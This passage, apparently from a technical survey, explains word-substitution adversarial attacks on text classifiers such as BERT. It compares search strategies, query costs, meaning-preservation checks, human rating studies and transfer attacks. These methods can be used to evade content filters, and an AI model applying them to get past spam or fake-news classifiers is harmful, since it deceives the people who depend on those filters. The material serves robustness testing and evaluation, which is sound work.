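Full greedy search needs more queries than following a ranking, and the gap widens as the text gets longer. For a 200-word review with 100 content words and ten changes, TextFooler, which follows a ranking, would need about 300 queries and full greedy search about 9,550. A longer text has more words to try at each step and usually needs more steps, so the number of queries in a full greedy or beam search grows roughly with the square of the length, while the number needed to follow a ranking grows in proportion to the length.

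Yoo and colleagues measured the difference in their benchmark. These are their results for BERT with synonyms from WordNet, with the average number of queries per successful attack:

| Search | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | MR: success | MR: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Deletion order | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| PWWS order | 58.2% | 395 | 58.2% | 71 |
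| Full greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

On the short MR texts, beam search is a good choice because it had the highest success rate with a moderate number of queries. On Yelp, particle-swarm search had a success rate 7.6 percentage points higher than beam search but used three times as many queries. Across the whole benchmark, particle-swarm search averaged only 1.2 points higher than beam search and used about six times as many queries, even with one extreme case excluded from the query comparison.

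Genetic search is harder to justify, since it used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one. PWWS order is also much less appealing on short texts. It used more queries than full greedy search in eight comparisons on MR and SNLI, probably because it had to try every candidate before making its first change, while full greedy search could stop after one or two rounds.

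Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and a ranked search for anything longer than a few sentences, unless the number of queries doesn't matter. They also compared how many attacks succeeded within different query limits. On Yelp and MR, ranked searches did well under low limits, but full greedy and beam searches overtook them as the limit rose. On SNLI, ranking the words often took more queries than it saved. In attacks on BERT that drew candidates from word vectors, full greedy search took seven queries per success, while ranking words by deletion took 22.

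On long texts, PARSE can match the success rate of full greedy search with far fewer queries. In Zhan and colleagues' tests on Yelp, with HowNet candidates and a convolutional network as the target, PARSE with a beam width of 8 succeeded on 96.8% of texts with 1,065 queries per text, while full greedy search succeeded on 96.4% with 3,327. A plain ranking used only 221 queries per text but succeeded on 91.8%.

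The choice of search also affects what a tester can conclude about a model from a failed attack. In the Yelp results above, deletion order failed on 45.7% of the reviews, while particle-swarm search failed on 25.1% under the same constraints. A tester who used only deletion order would have counted many reviews as safe even though a permitted combination of synonyms could change their label.

### Search compared with constraints

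Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had reported for the genetic attack. The two attacks used different constraints as well as different searches, so the comparison didn't show which search was better. Morris and colleagues ran both searches on 1,000 MR texts against BERT, first with TextFooler's constraints and then with stricter constraints of their own.

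| | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Success, original constraints | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Queries, original constraints | 77.0 | 3,225.7 |
| Success, strict constraints | 10.6% | 12.0% |
| Queries, strict constraints | 27.1 | 4,431.6 |

Genetic search was more successful than TextFooler's search under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser constraints. Genetic search raised the success rate by only 3.9 percentage points under the original constraints, with about 42 times as many queries, and by only 1.4 points under the strict ones, with about 164 times as many. Tightening the constraints had a far larger effect, reducing the success rate of both searches by more than 80 points.

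The better search also changes only slightly fewer words, which doesn't make up for poor constraints. Under the original constraints, genetic search replaced 17.2% of the words and TextFooler's search replaced 18.9%. Under the strict constraints, the rates were 11.0% and 11.1%.

### Searching with labels only

All these searches use the classifier's probabilities to decide which changes help. An attacker who sees only labels can instead alter the text heavily enough to change the label, then make it more like the original while checking that the label stays wrong.

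*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) begins by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes. This might turn the invented review into "A bland screenplay squanders two talented performers". The attack then repeats two steps.

In the first, it tries restoring each original word separately and records which restorations leave the label wrong. It then restores those words one at a time, starting with the one that makes the text most similar to the original, and stops when another restoration would bring back the correct label. If it can restore "script", "gifted" and "actors" together, the text becomes "A bland script squanders two gifted actors".

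In the second step, the attack looks for closer synonyms for the words that still differ from the original text. It tends to start with the replacements furthest from their originals in counter-fitted vector space. To avoid testing a word's whole list of synonyms, it samples five and looks for one that keeps the classifier's label wrong. It uses that synonym to narrow the list, then tries the remaining words in order of similarity to the original. For "dull", the search might move from "bland" to "drab".

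Liu and colleagues compared SSPAttack with two other label-only attacks: HLGA, which uses a genetic search, and TextHoaxer, which searches in word-vector space. The results below are for BERT. Similarity is the sentence encoder's score comparing the original and altered texts.

| Attack | MR: similarity | MR: words changed | IMDB: similarity | IMDB: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLGA | 64.6% | 13.3% | 86.9% | 3.4% |
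| TextHoaxer | 67.1% | 11.9% | 84.9% | 4.9% |
| SSPAttack | 73.5% | 10.6% | 90.9% | 2.5% |

After-attack accuracy was 1.0% on MR and 0.1% on IMDB for all three attacks, because it depended only on the random first stage. For this kind of attack, a success rate close to 100% is weak evidence of a good search, since it means that some random mixture of synonyms changed the label, however heavily it altered the text. The similarity scores and the number of changed words measure how much the search then improved the result.

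The query budget also affects label-only attacks differently. A ranked attack may run out of queries before it finds a successful text, whereas SSPAttack uses any queries left after its first success to bring that text closer to the original. Liu and colleagues tested limits of 100, 400, 700 and 1,000 queries for this stage on IMDB, and average similarity rose with each increase. Published label-only results should therefore give the query budget alongside the similarity.

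The final text can still be poor. In a negative film review that Liu and colleagues give as an example, SSPAttack replaced "characters" with "distinctive", turning "cardboard characters" into the ungrammatical "cardboard distinctive". "Distinctive" is also usually a word of praise.

### Removing unneeded changes

Attacks that use probabilities can also finish by restoring any original words that didn't need replacing. Early changes in a greedy attack often become unnecessary after later ones, and testing each changed word takes only one query. In the invented review, restoring "wastes" while keeping "drab" gives a P(negative) of 0.58, and restoring "dull" while keeping "squanders" gives 0.68. Either restoration would bring back the correct label, so the attack needs both changes.

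TAMPERS combines restoration with a second search. Zhao and colleagues first use a greedy pass to find a set of changes that fools the classifier. They then restore the least important changed word and run a small genetic search for new replacements for the other changed words. They repeat this, restoring one more word each time, until the search fails, and keep the last text that fooled the classifier.

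Against BERT on IMDB, TAMPERS replaced 2.3% of the words, compared with 5.1% for PWWS and 8.7% for TextFooler. In a review of average length, that is about five words instead of 11 or 20. TAMPERS also combines candidates from WordNet and HowNet, so restoration probably explains only part of the gap. Limiting the genetic search to words that the greedy pass had already changed kept the running time down to 98 seconds per review, compared with 2,477 for the original genetic attack.

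Changing fewer words doesn't always keep a text closer to the original. On Yelp, TAMPERS replaced 4.3% of the words and BERT-Attack replaced 6.8%, but BERT-Attack's texts had a slightly higher average similarity score (89.7% against 89.1%). One bad replacement can alter the meaning more than several good ones, as when TAMPERS turned "a good film" into "a harmless film".

Restoring original words may also make a failed attack succeed. In the earlier example with three ranked words, changing all three left the probability of the correct label at 0.53. Restoring word 2 would lower it to 0.47 and change the label. TextFooler would miss this combination because it returns no altered text if it reaches the end of its ranking without success. Trying one restoration at a time before stopping would find such cases with a few extra queries.

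## Checking that the meaning has survived

An attack can change a classifier's label by changing what the text means. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, TextFooler changed a line praising a film as "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to call it "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The BERT classifier's label changed from positive to negative, but a human reader might well also judge the new line negative.

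Attacks try to preserve meaning with two automatic checks. The first requires a minimum similarity between the vectors of the original word and its replacement, so it can't take the rest of the sentence into account. The second, which should account for that context, compares the original and altered texts and rejects the altered one if the cosine similarity between their sentence-encoder vectors is too low.

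The settings vary widely. This table mostly follows a list compiled by Chiang and Lee:

| Attack | Sentence encoder | Minimum cosine similarity | Text compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | None | None | None |
| BERT-Attack | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.2 to 0.7, depending on version and dataset | Whole text |
| CLARE | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.7 | 15 words |
| TextFooler | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.878 | 15 words |
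| A2T | DistilBERT | 0.9 | 15 words |
| BAE | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.936 | 15 words |
| Stricter TextFooler | BERT | 0.98 | 15 words |

Chiang and Lee list the Universal Sentence Encoder in the last row, but Morris and colleagues, who built that attack, say they used a BERT encoder trained to judge similarity. Different encoders can give the same pair of texts different scores, so a threshold of 0.98 on one encoder isn't necessarily stricter than 0.936 on another.

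TextFooler's odd figure of 0.878 comes from a coding slip. Some attacks measure the angle θ between the two vectors, in radians, and convert it to an angular similarity:

angular similarity = 1 − θ/π

According to a comment in TextAttack's code, the original TextFooler code left out the division by π, which made the check much stricter than its stated minimum of 0.5 implies. The code allowed angles only up to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees, a cosine of 0.878) instead of 90 degrees (a cosine of 0).

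When Jin and colleagues removed the text check, BERT's after-attack accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB, so the check had been stopping some attacks. In the line "like a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was on and "mise" when it was off. "Spot" is the better synonym, but both replacements lose the reference to the television series *Melrose Place*.

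### Windows and previous steps

Most of these attacks compare only a window of text, made up of the changed word and the seven words on each side. In a 215-word review, one new word hardly changes the whole text's vector, but it makes up one fifteenth of a window. Chiang and Lee found that similarity scores were even higher for whole texts than for windows. The same threshold is therefore stricter with a window, but comparing windows can't reveal that a new word contradicts something later in the review.

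TextAttack's version of TextFooler skips the check for texts shorter than the window, such as the seven-word "A dull script wastes two gifted actors". When Jin and colleagues removed the check on SNLI, whose sentences average eight words, after-attack accuracy fell only from 4.0% to 3.6%. They suggest that the encoder is less sensitive to changes in short sentences. Another possible explanation is that their code, like TextAttack's, skipped or relaxed the check for short texts.

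The check also depends on which earlier text the attack uses for comparison. Suppose an attack changes four words close together, and the similarities come out as follows:

| Words changed | Similarity to the previous version | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

With a minimum cosine similarity of 0.878, all four changes pass if the attack compares each version with the previous one, but the third fails if it compares them with the original. Small losses of meaning can add up when the attack checks only one step at a time. In principle, two steps of 0.5 radians, each a cosine of about 0.878, could put the vectors one radian apart, a cosine of 0.54. The choice of comparison matters less in long texts, where the changed words are often too far apart to share a window.

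Accounts of TextFooler differ on whether it compares each new version of the text with the original or with the version from the previous step. Chiang and Lee list it as using the original. TextAttack's implementation uses the previous step, as does the pseudocode in Jin and colleagues' paper, which uses the original only to choose between candidates that change the label. A tester who wants the threshold to limit the total change needs to switch TextAttack's comparison setting to the original.

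### What the checks can tell apart

Chiang and Lee tested whether the word check separates matched-sense synonyms from other kinds of replacement. They used the words that TextFooler had changed in AG's News stories and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of accepted words that are matched-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of matched-sense synonyms that the check accepts. The AUPR summarises both over every threshold. On their scale, a perfect check scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

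| Matched-sense synonyms compared with | AUPR |
|---|---|
| Synonyms of another sense | 0.627 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Antonyms | 0.980 |

So the check is good at rejecting unrelated words and antonyms, which counter-fitting pushes apart, but poor at rejecting synonyms of the wrong sense.

The text check didn't fill this gap in Chiang and Lee's second test. They replaced the words at one to ten of the positions TextFooler had changed, using a single type of replacement, such as antonyms or synonyms with the matching sense. They then compared the results with the originals, using the Universal Sentence Encoder and a 15-word window.

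Average similarity was about the same for matched-sense synonyms, synonyms of another sense and antonyms. Even random common words generally kept similarity above about 0.80, while many attacks set their minimum at around 0.85 or lower. The scores for different types of replacement also overlapped heavily, so no threshold could separate them. Other encoders behaved similarly. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because most encoders were not trained to tell apart sentences that share nearly all their words.

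Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, got a more favourable result for similarity scores. They asked people to judge 400 replacements in context and found that those with high word or sentence similarity were much more likely to preserve the meaning. This is probably compatible with Chiang and Lee's finding, because a similarity score can help reject the worst candidates but be little help in choosing between the rest. Hauser and colleagues pooled replacements from four attacks, including many unrelated words suggested by BERT, and Chiang and Lee also found unrelated words easy to reject with the word check.

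### What people say about TextFooler's texts

Human ratings of how well TextFooler preserves meaning range from very good to mediocre. Jin and colleagues had judges compare 100 altered texts from each of two datasets with the originals, scoring each 1 for similar, 0.5 for ambiguous and 0 for dissimilar. The average scores were 0.91 for MR and 0.86 for SNLI.

Morris and colleagues instead asked people to rate their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed 4, or "agree", as the lowest acceptable average. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 across IMDB, Yelp and MR, and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. On MR alone, TextFooler's average was 3.37, which is about 0.59 when the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues' study of the same dataset reported 0.91.

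The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap. Changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" gives a similar line with a different meaning. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts similar if they share most of their words. Hauser and colleagues add that raters are unlikely to look for a few changed words in two long documents, so the survey should point out the changes.

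Nobody put both questions to the same people about the same texts, though, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown. The studies differed in other ways:

- Jin and colleagues' MR texts came from attacks on a small neural network, while Morris and colleagues' came from attacks on BERT. TextFooler had to change slightly more words to fool BERT (16.7% against 14.9% in Jin and colleagues' tests).
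- Jin and colleagues used two native speakers for each task, after a trial batch. Morris and colleagues collected ten answers per text from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.
- Jin and colleagues' scale had three options, so a judge who thought a text was mostly similar may have given it full marks.

A larger study supports the less favourable result. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine attacks on film and service reviews. Participants judged whether altered texts preserved the original meaning, answering "no" (1), "somehow" (2), "almost" (3) or "yes" (4). TextFooler averaged 2.47, the third-highest score, and the nine attacks together averaged 2.11. Because the researchers chose texts so that small and large numbers of changes were equally common,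 these averages may differ from those for each attack's normal output.

### Estimating how many altered texts are valid

An average rating doesn't show how many altered texts preserve the meaning. Hauser and colleagues tried to estimate this from ratings of individual replacements. Crowd workers rated how strongly they agreed that a replacement preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". Some workers saw only the two words, and others saw them in an 11-word fragment of the text.

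| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 |

PWWS's ratings dropped the most when raters saw the context, as expected for an attack that often picks synonyms of the wrong sense. BAE, which requires very high sentence similarity, succeeded on 14% of AG's News texts in Hauser and colleagues' tests, while BERT-Attack, which required a similarity of only 0.2, succeeded on 79%. BAE's replacements still got the lowest ratings. The two attacks differ in other ways, but this suggests that a high sentence-similarity threshold can make an attack fail more often without improving its replacements.

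To get from single replacements to whole texts, Hauser and colleagues counted a text as valid only if every change in it was valid. Let q be the share of replacements that pass, and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change i words. Their estimate is then

P(valid) ≈ p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

When judged in context, 24% of TextFooler's replacements met the minimum rating of 5. At that rate, a text with two changes would have a 5.8% (0.24²) chance of being valid, and one with three changes a 1.4% chance. Overall, an estimated 4% of TextFooler's successful texts and 1% of BAE's were valid. These estimates are the basis for the claim that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks analysed did not preserve meaning.

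The formula assumes that the changes in a text are independent, but they aren't, because some texts offer better synonyms than others. Suppose that in half the texts each replacement has a 48% chance of being valid, and in the other half none is valid. The average is still 24%, but texts with two changes would be valid 11.5% of the time (half of 0.48²), twice what the formula gives. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate of the share of valid texts is too high, not too low. They argue that most of the attacks choose an unusually mild final change, and that readers are less forgiving of a text with several changes. Without ratings of whole texts, it's hard to say which effect is larger.

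In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed people pairs of whole texts with the changed words highlighted, and asked them to rate how close each pair was, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). About 42% of TextFooler's MR texts scored 1 or 2, though only 17% scored 1. Being close is a looser requirement than having the same meaning, but these results suggest that 4% is too low, at least for short reviews.

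### A version with stricter thresholds

The stricter TextFooler described earlier, which Morris and colleagues call TFAdjusted, takes both its similarity thresholds from human judgements and adds a grammar check.

Morris and colleagues fixed the minimum word similarity at 0.9 and tested five minimum sentence similarities, from 0.95 to 0.99. They generated 100 altered texts at each value and collected ten ratings for each text. They chose 0.98 because raters agreed on average that the changes at that value preserved the meaning.

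The attack on BERT then succeeded far less often. The last three rows show what happened when they removed one of the three checks:

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Success without the word check | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
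| Success without the sentence check | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Success without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The word check mattered most. Without it, TFAdjusted succeeded on IMDB slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even with a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98.

Success rates on the entailment datasets fell just as sharply, from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI and from 95.1% to 14.8% on MultiNLI. But Morris and colleagues didn't collect human ratings for these datasets, so it isn't clear whether thresholds chosen for reviews are strict enough for entailment.

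Many of TFAdjusted's replacements are other forms of the original word, so its higher ratings don't mean that it found better synonyms. On Yelp, the average rating was just below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues set. Because the ratings are averages, some of the IMDB and MR texts could also have scored well below that minimum.

### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

To show that a classifier has made a mistake, a tester needs to know that the substitution hasn't changed the correct label. This is a separate question from whether the meaning has survived. In the earlier example, replacing "kid" with "girl" doesn't change a review's sentiment, but it changes the correct label in the entailment task from "entailment" to "neutral", so a model that changes its answer to "neutral" is right.

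In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, participants gave the correct sentiment to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts and 88.8% of the original texts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet TextFooler scored only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning, because its substitutions often changed what a review said but not whether the reviewer liked the film.

Other attacks changed the sentiment much more often. For BAE and CLARE, participants agreed with the original label only 55.4% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier was therefore probably right about many of the texts it seemed to misclassify.

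These figures also show why a human check should include original texts. People disagreed with the recorded label for about 11% of the originals, so the attack accounts for little of the 14% disagreement on TextFooler's texts. Jin and colleagues found that human labels for the original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. Agreement may be lower on SNLI because small changes in meaning matter more for entailment, or because SNLI has three labels instead of two, which leaves more room for disagreement. Jin and colleagues also don't say how often two people agreed about the same original text.

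A text can also fail both tests. In a negative review from Morris and colleagues' random sample, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", which nearly reverses the meaning of the second half. The classifier then classified the review as positive with 99.8% confidence, which is difficult to call an error given the change in meaning.

### Whether readers notice

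Even a text with the right meaning and label may look odd. Morris and colleagues showed people a mixture of original and altered MR lines and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. People called 57.0% of TextFooler's lines altered, along with 18.6% of the originals. Their overall accuracy was therefore 69.2%, while guessing would have given 50%. For TFAdjusted, accuracy fell to 58.8%. The 69.2% figure covers both original and altered lines, though Tonni and colleagues cite it as the share of TextFooler's texts that people found suspicious.

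Dyrmishi and colleagues got similar results. People thought a computer had altered 61.5% of the TextFooler texts and 21.4% of the originals. Across the nine attacks, the figure ranged from 46.5% to 68.5%. People suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear, but only 25.5% of those they rated clearest. Suspicion also rose with the number of changed words.

One of their findings may be reversed. They report that people were less suspicious of altered texts with grammatical errors (44.6%) than of those without (73.0%), and conclude that errors don't make a text seem unnatural. But their questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so a "yes" meant that the grammar was fine. If the analysis treated "yes" as reporting an error, the two percentages are swapped. The rest of the data fits this explanation. CLARE had the highest rate of errors when people saw its texts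 alone and the lowest rate of added errors when they saw the originals too, while BERT-Attack had the reverse. The result is therefore not reliable evidence that readers ignore bad grammar.

Work in 2025 treated suspicion as a matter of degree. Tonni and colleagues describe an earlier study in which they asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how suspicious TextFooler's altered film reviews were. They then trained a model to predict the ratings and used it to guide the attack towards less suspicious texts.

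Their later study tested whether altered names, wrong inflections and foreign words make an altered text seem further from its original. In one customer review, for example, TextFooler altered a name by changing "from the us and china" to "from the us and porcelain". Texts were rated on how close they seemed to their originals, with higher scores meaning less close. Those with altered names averaged 3.12, compared with 2.82 overall. Wrong inflections and foreign words had no statistically significant effect, and the three kinds of change together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

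Tonni and colleagues then blocked all three kinds of change and reran the attack on the 449 texts with the worst ratings. The new versions of 247 texts were rated better than the old ones. This may overstate the benefit, because people disagreed a good deal about closeness, so some texts probably got a bad score by chance and would have improved on a second rating without any changes. The overall average improved from 2.82 to 2.54, but only after they kept the new version where it had scored better and the old one where it hadn't. Rating the old versions again would have given a fairer comparison. Blocking changes to names still seems sensible, since a different name usually changes the facts.

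### What the criticisms leave standing

Some successful attacks preserve the meaning, even though the average altered text is rated poorly. TFAdjusted still changed BERT's label on about one in seven IMDB reviews. In one news story in Chiang and Lee's paper, it replaced "goods" with "wares" and "tax" with "taxation", and the classifier assigned the story a different topic. The new wording is a little stiff, but it means the same thing.

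Strict thresholds also reject some good replacements. Hauser and colleagues note that people judged some changes valid that fell below Morris and colleagues' similarity thresholds. In the same random sample as "just memorable", TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". That seems at least as good as many of the inflection changes that TFAdjusted accepts, but TFAdjusted found no successful attack on that review. A more thorough search might also find valid texts that TFAdjusted's greedy search missed. TFAdjusted's success rate could therefore understate BERT's weakness, but it could also overstate it, since not every text TFAdjusted produced was valid.

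A real attacker may not need flawless prose either. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that phishing emails and fake news have to convince human readers as well as get past a filter, so unnatural texts pose little threat. This is reasonable for messages that depend on trust, but an insult can still hurt in clumsy English, and a spammer needs only a few readers to respond. People who open an email also haven't been warned, as the survey participants were, that a computer may have altered it. An attacker can also generate many altered texts and send only the best one.

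Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the situation. A readable message that still serves its purpose might be enough to show that a filter is easy to evade, but showing that a model doesn't understand synonyms requires replacements that are synonyms in context.

### A protocol for checking by hand

The following procedure combines the better parts of these studies. It should be practical for about a hundred texts.

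1. Draw a random sample from all the successful altered texts. To compare two attacks, use the same originals for both.
2. Show the altered texts one at a time, mixed with an equal number of unaltered ones, and ask people to give each a label. If suspicion matters, also ask whether each text is real or computer-altered. Nobody should see both versions of a text at this stage.
3. Then show each altered text beside its original, with the changes highlighted. Ask how far people agree that the changes preserve the original meaning, from 1 to 5. Ask separately whether the changes added any grammatical errors.
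4. Use fluent readers who understand the task, and ideally collect ten ratings per text. Language level can affect the results: in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, native speakers gave lower scores for meaning than people with limited working English. Entailment also needs a short test of whether raters understand the labels.
5. Include some pairs with obvious answers, such as a sentence and its negation, to identify careless raters. Add some careful substitutions made by a person, which show what rating a good attack could hope for.
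6. Set the pass mark before collecting any ratings. A reasonable rule is that a text passes if its average rating for meaning is at least 4 and most raters give it the original label.

An evaluation should report the share of texts that pass as well as the average rating. If half the texts score 5 and half score 3, the average is 4 but only half of them pass. With a sample of 100, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

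Multiplying the attack success rate by the pass rate corrects it for invalid altered texts. If an attack succeeds on 85% of texts and 40% of the sampled results pass, it has found valid altered texts for about 34% of the originals (0.85 × 0.40). This is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability under that test, because a search with better constraints might find valid altered texts for some of the other originals.

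A paper should give the exact wording of the questions, the number and background of the raters, how often they agreed, and their answers for the unaltered texts. For the automatic checks, it should name the encoder and give the threshold, the window size and the text used for comparison. Printing a few randomly chosen altered texts in full beside their originals would let readers judge the quality themselves.

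## Results on trained classifiers and large language models

In 2019, when BERT was among the strongest text classifiers available, TextFooler cut its accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. Jin and colleagues ran the same attack on seven datasets, using 1,000 texts from each. These are their results for BERT:

| Dataset | Labels | Average words | Accuracy before | After-attack accuracy | Perturbed-word rate |
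|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews, one sentence) | 2 | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| AG's News (topics) | 4 | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Fake news (real or fake) | 2 | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 3 | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| MultiNLI (entailment) | 3 | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

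The Yelp figures come from the paper's results table, and the paper's text gives slightly different ones (95.6% and 6.8%). All of these results depend on TextFooler's loose constraints. Morris and colleagues' version of TextFooler, which uses stricter constraints, succeeded on at most 13.9% of reviews.

Older networks did worse than BERT under attack on all five classification datasets. On IMDB, the accuracy of WordCNN, a convolutional network, fell from 89.2% to 0.0% with 3.5% of the words changed. The accuracy of WordLSTM, which reads a text one word at a time, fell from 89.8% to 0.3% with 5.1% of the words changed. Jin and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. SNLI is an exception, since ESIM, an older entailment network, kept 5.1% accuracy and BERT kept 4.0%.

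### Length, labels and direction

MR and IMDB are the best pair for judging the effect of length because both contain film reviews with the same two labels. BERT's after-attack accuracy was similar on both. The attack changed a much smaller share of the words on IMDB, but 6.1% of a 215-word review is about 13 words, compared with about three in an MR sentence. A long review gives the attack more words to choose from, but it also contains more evidence for the correct label. On fake news, the attack changed 11.7% of the words, or more than 100 in an 885-word article, yet BERT's after-attack accuracy was highest there.

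Attacks on AG's News, which has four labels, had to change the highest share of words. With two labels, the prediction changes once the correct label's probability falls below 0.5, but with four, the correct label can still rank first at 0.35 if the other 0.65 is spread fairly evenly. That should make a prediction harder to change, but these results don't isolate the effect. BERT's after-attack accuracy was lowest on SNLI, which has three labels, and a news story may also reveal its topic through many words. Retraining BERT on two of the AG topics and repeating the attack would be a better test.

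Jin and colleagues also found it easy to make classifiers label real news as fake and much harder to make them label fake news as real, though they give no separate figures for the two directions. This may be because clumsy wording is itself a sign of fake news, so a bad synonym makes the "fake" label more likely whichever word it replaces.

The attack's overall success rate on the fake-news dataset was 80.3%, but somebody spreading false stories needs fake articles to be classified as real, which is the harder direction. If half the correctly classified articles were real and the attack succeeded on all of them, its success rate on fake articles would be only about 61%. Any test where one kind of mistake is worse than the other should report success separately for each original label.

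Jin and colleagues also give an average sentence-encoder similarity for each dataset, from 0.45 on SNLI to 0.86 on IMDB for BERT. These averages add little information beyond the perturbed-word rate, which explained 94% of the variation in similarity for classification and 97% for entailment in a linear regression. Jin and colleagues take this as support for both measures, but it could also mean that the similarity scores mostly reflect how many words changed.

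### Whether the altered texts fool other models

A tester who can't query the target model freely might run the attack on a substitute and then submit the results to the target. This works only if the altered texts transfer, meaning that texts made to fool one model also fool another. Jin and colleagues took the IMDB texts that had fooled each model and gave them to the other two. The table shows the second model's accuracy, so a lower number means better transfer:

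| Texts made to fool | Accuracy of WordCNN | Accuracy of WordLSTM | Accuracy of BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | – | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| WordLSTM | 74.9% | – | 87.9% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 85.1% | – |

BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the altered reviews, all of which had fooled WordLSTM, compared with 90.9% of ordinary reviews. The alterations may have reduced BERT's accuracy by a little more than these three points, because WordLSTM had classified all the original versions correctly, so they were probably easier than average.

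Transfer was stronger on SNLI, where BERT's accuracy was 59.3% on texts made to fool ESIM and 67.7% on texts made to fool another network, InferSent. Some of this apparent transfer may come from substitutions that changed the correct label, since two good models would then both stop predicting the original one.

Only one of the four possible comparisons in Jin and colleagues' figures supports their claim that the texts made to fool BERT transferred best to other models. In that comparison, ESIM's accuracy was 54.6% on texts made for BERT and 62.7% on texts made for InferSent. On IMDB, the texts made for WordLSTM lowered WordCNN's accuracy far more than those made for BERT did.

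Even very similar models may not share weaknesses. Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, trained ten LSTM classifiers that differed in the length of their word vectors, from 100 to 1,100 numbers per word. They attacked each with a method based on TextFooler. On IMDB, the attacked model's accuracy fell from above 90% to between 22% and 33%, while the other nine scored between 68% and 86% on the same altered texts. The gap was much smaller on Twitter posts. For example, on texts altered to fool the 100-number model, that model's accuracy was 56.4%, while the others scored between 70.4% and 74.8%.

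Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to the mismatch in vector length. But their tables have only one model of each length, and separate training alone may give two models different weaknesses. Comparing two separately trained models with vectors of the same length would show whether separate training is enough to weaken transfer.

For a tester without access to the target, a successful transferred text is useful evidence because it shows that the target makes a real mistake. A failed one is much weaker evidence that the target is robust. A test using only texts made for WordLSTM would have made BERT look nearly immune on IMDB, but a direct attack cut its accuracy to 13.6%. The tester should also submit the original texts. BERT got 12.1% of the transferred reviews wrong, but it gets about 9% of ordinary reviews wrong anyway, so counting every error as a successful attack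 would exaggerate the result.

### When the model answers in words

The tester has to decide what to measure on a large language model because it writes an answer, whereas a trained classifier returns a probability for each label.

Some language model services return probabilities for tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a prompt asks for one word, and the model gives "negative" 0.60 and "positive" 0.15, with the rest spread over other words. If we count only the two labels, the probability of "negative" is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80, and TextFooler can use this number like a classifier's output. This works less well if the model writes out its reasoning first, because once it has written "so the reviewer disliked the film", the label that follows is almost certain, even if it was in doubt at the start.

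Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence, such as "A, 80%". Any chat model can do this, but the stated confidence is generated text and may not match the token probabilities.

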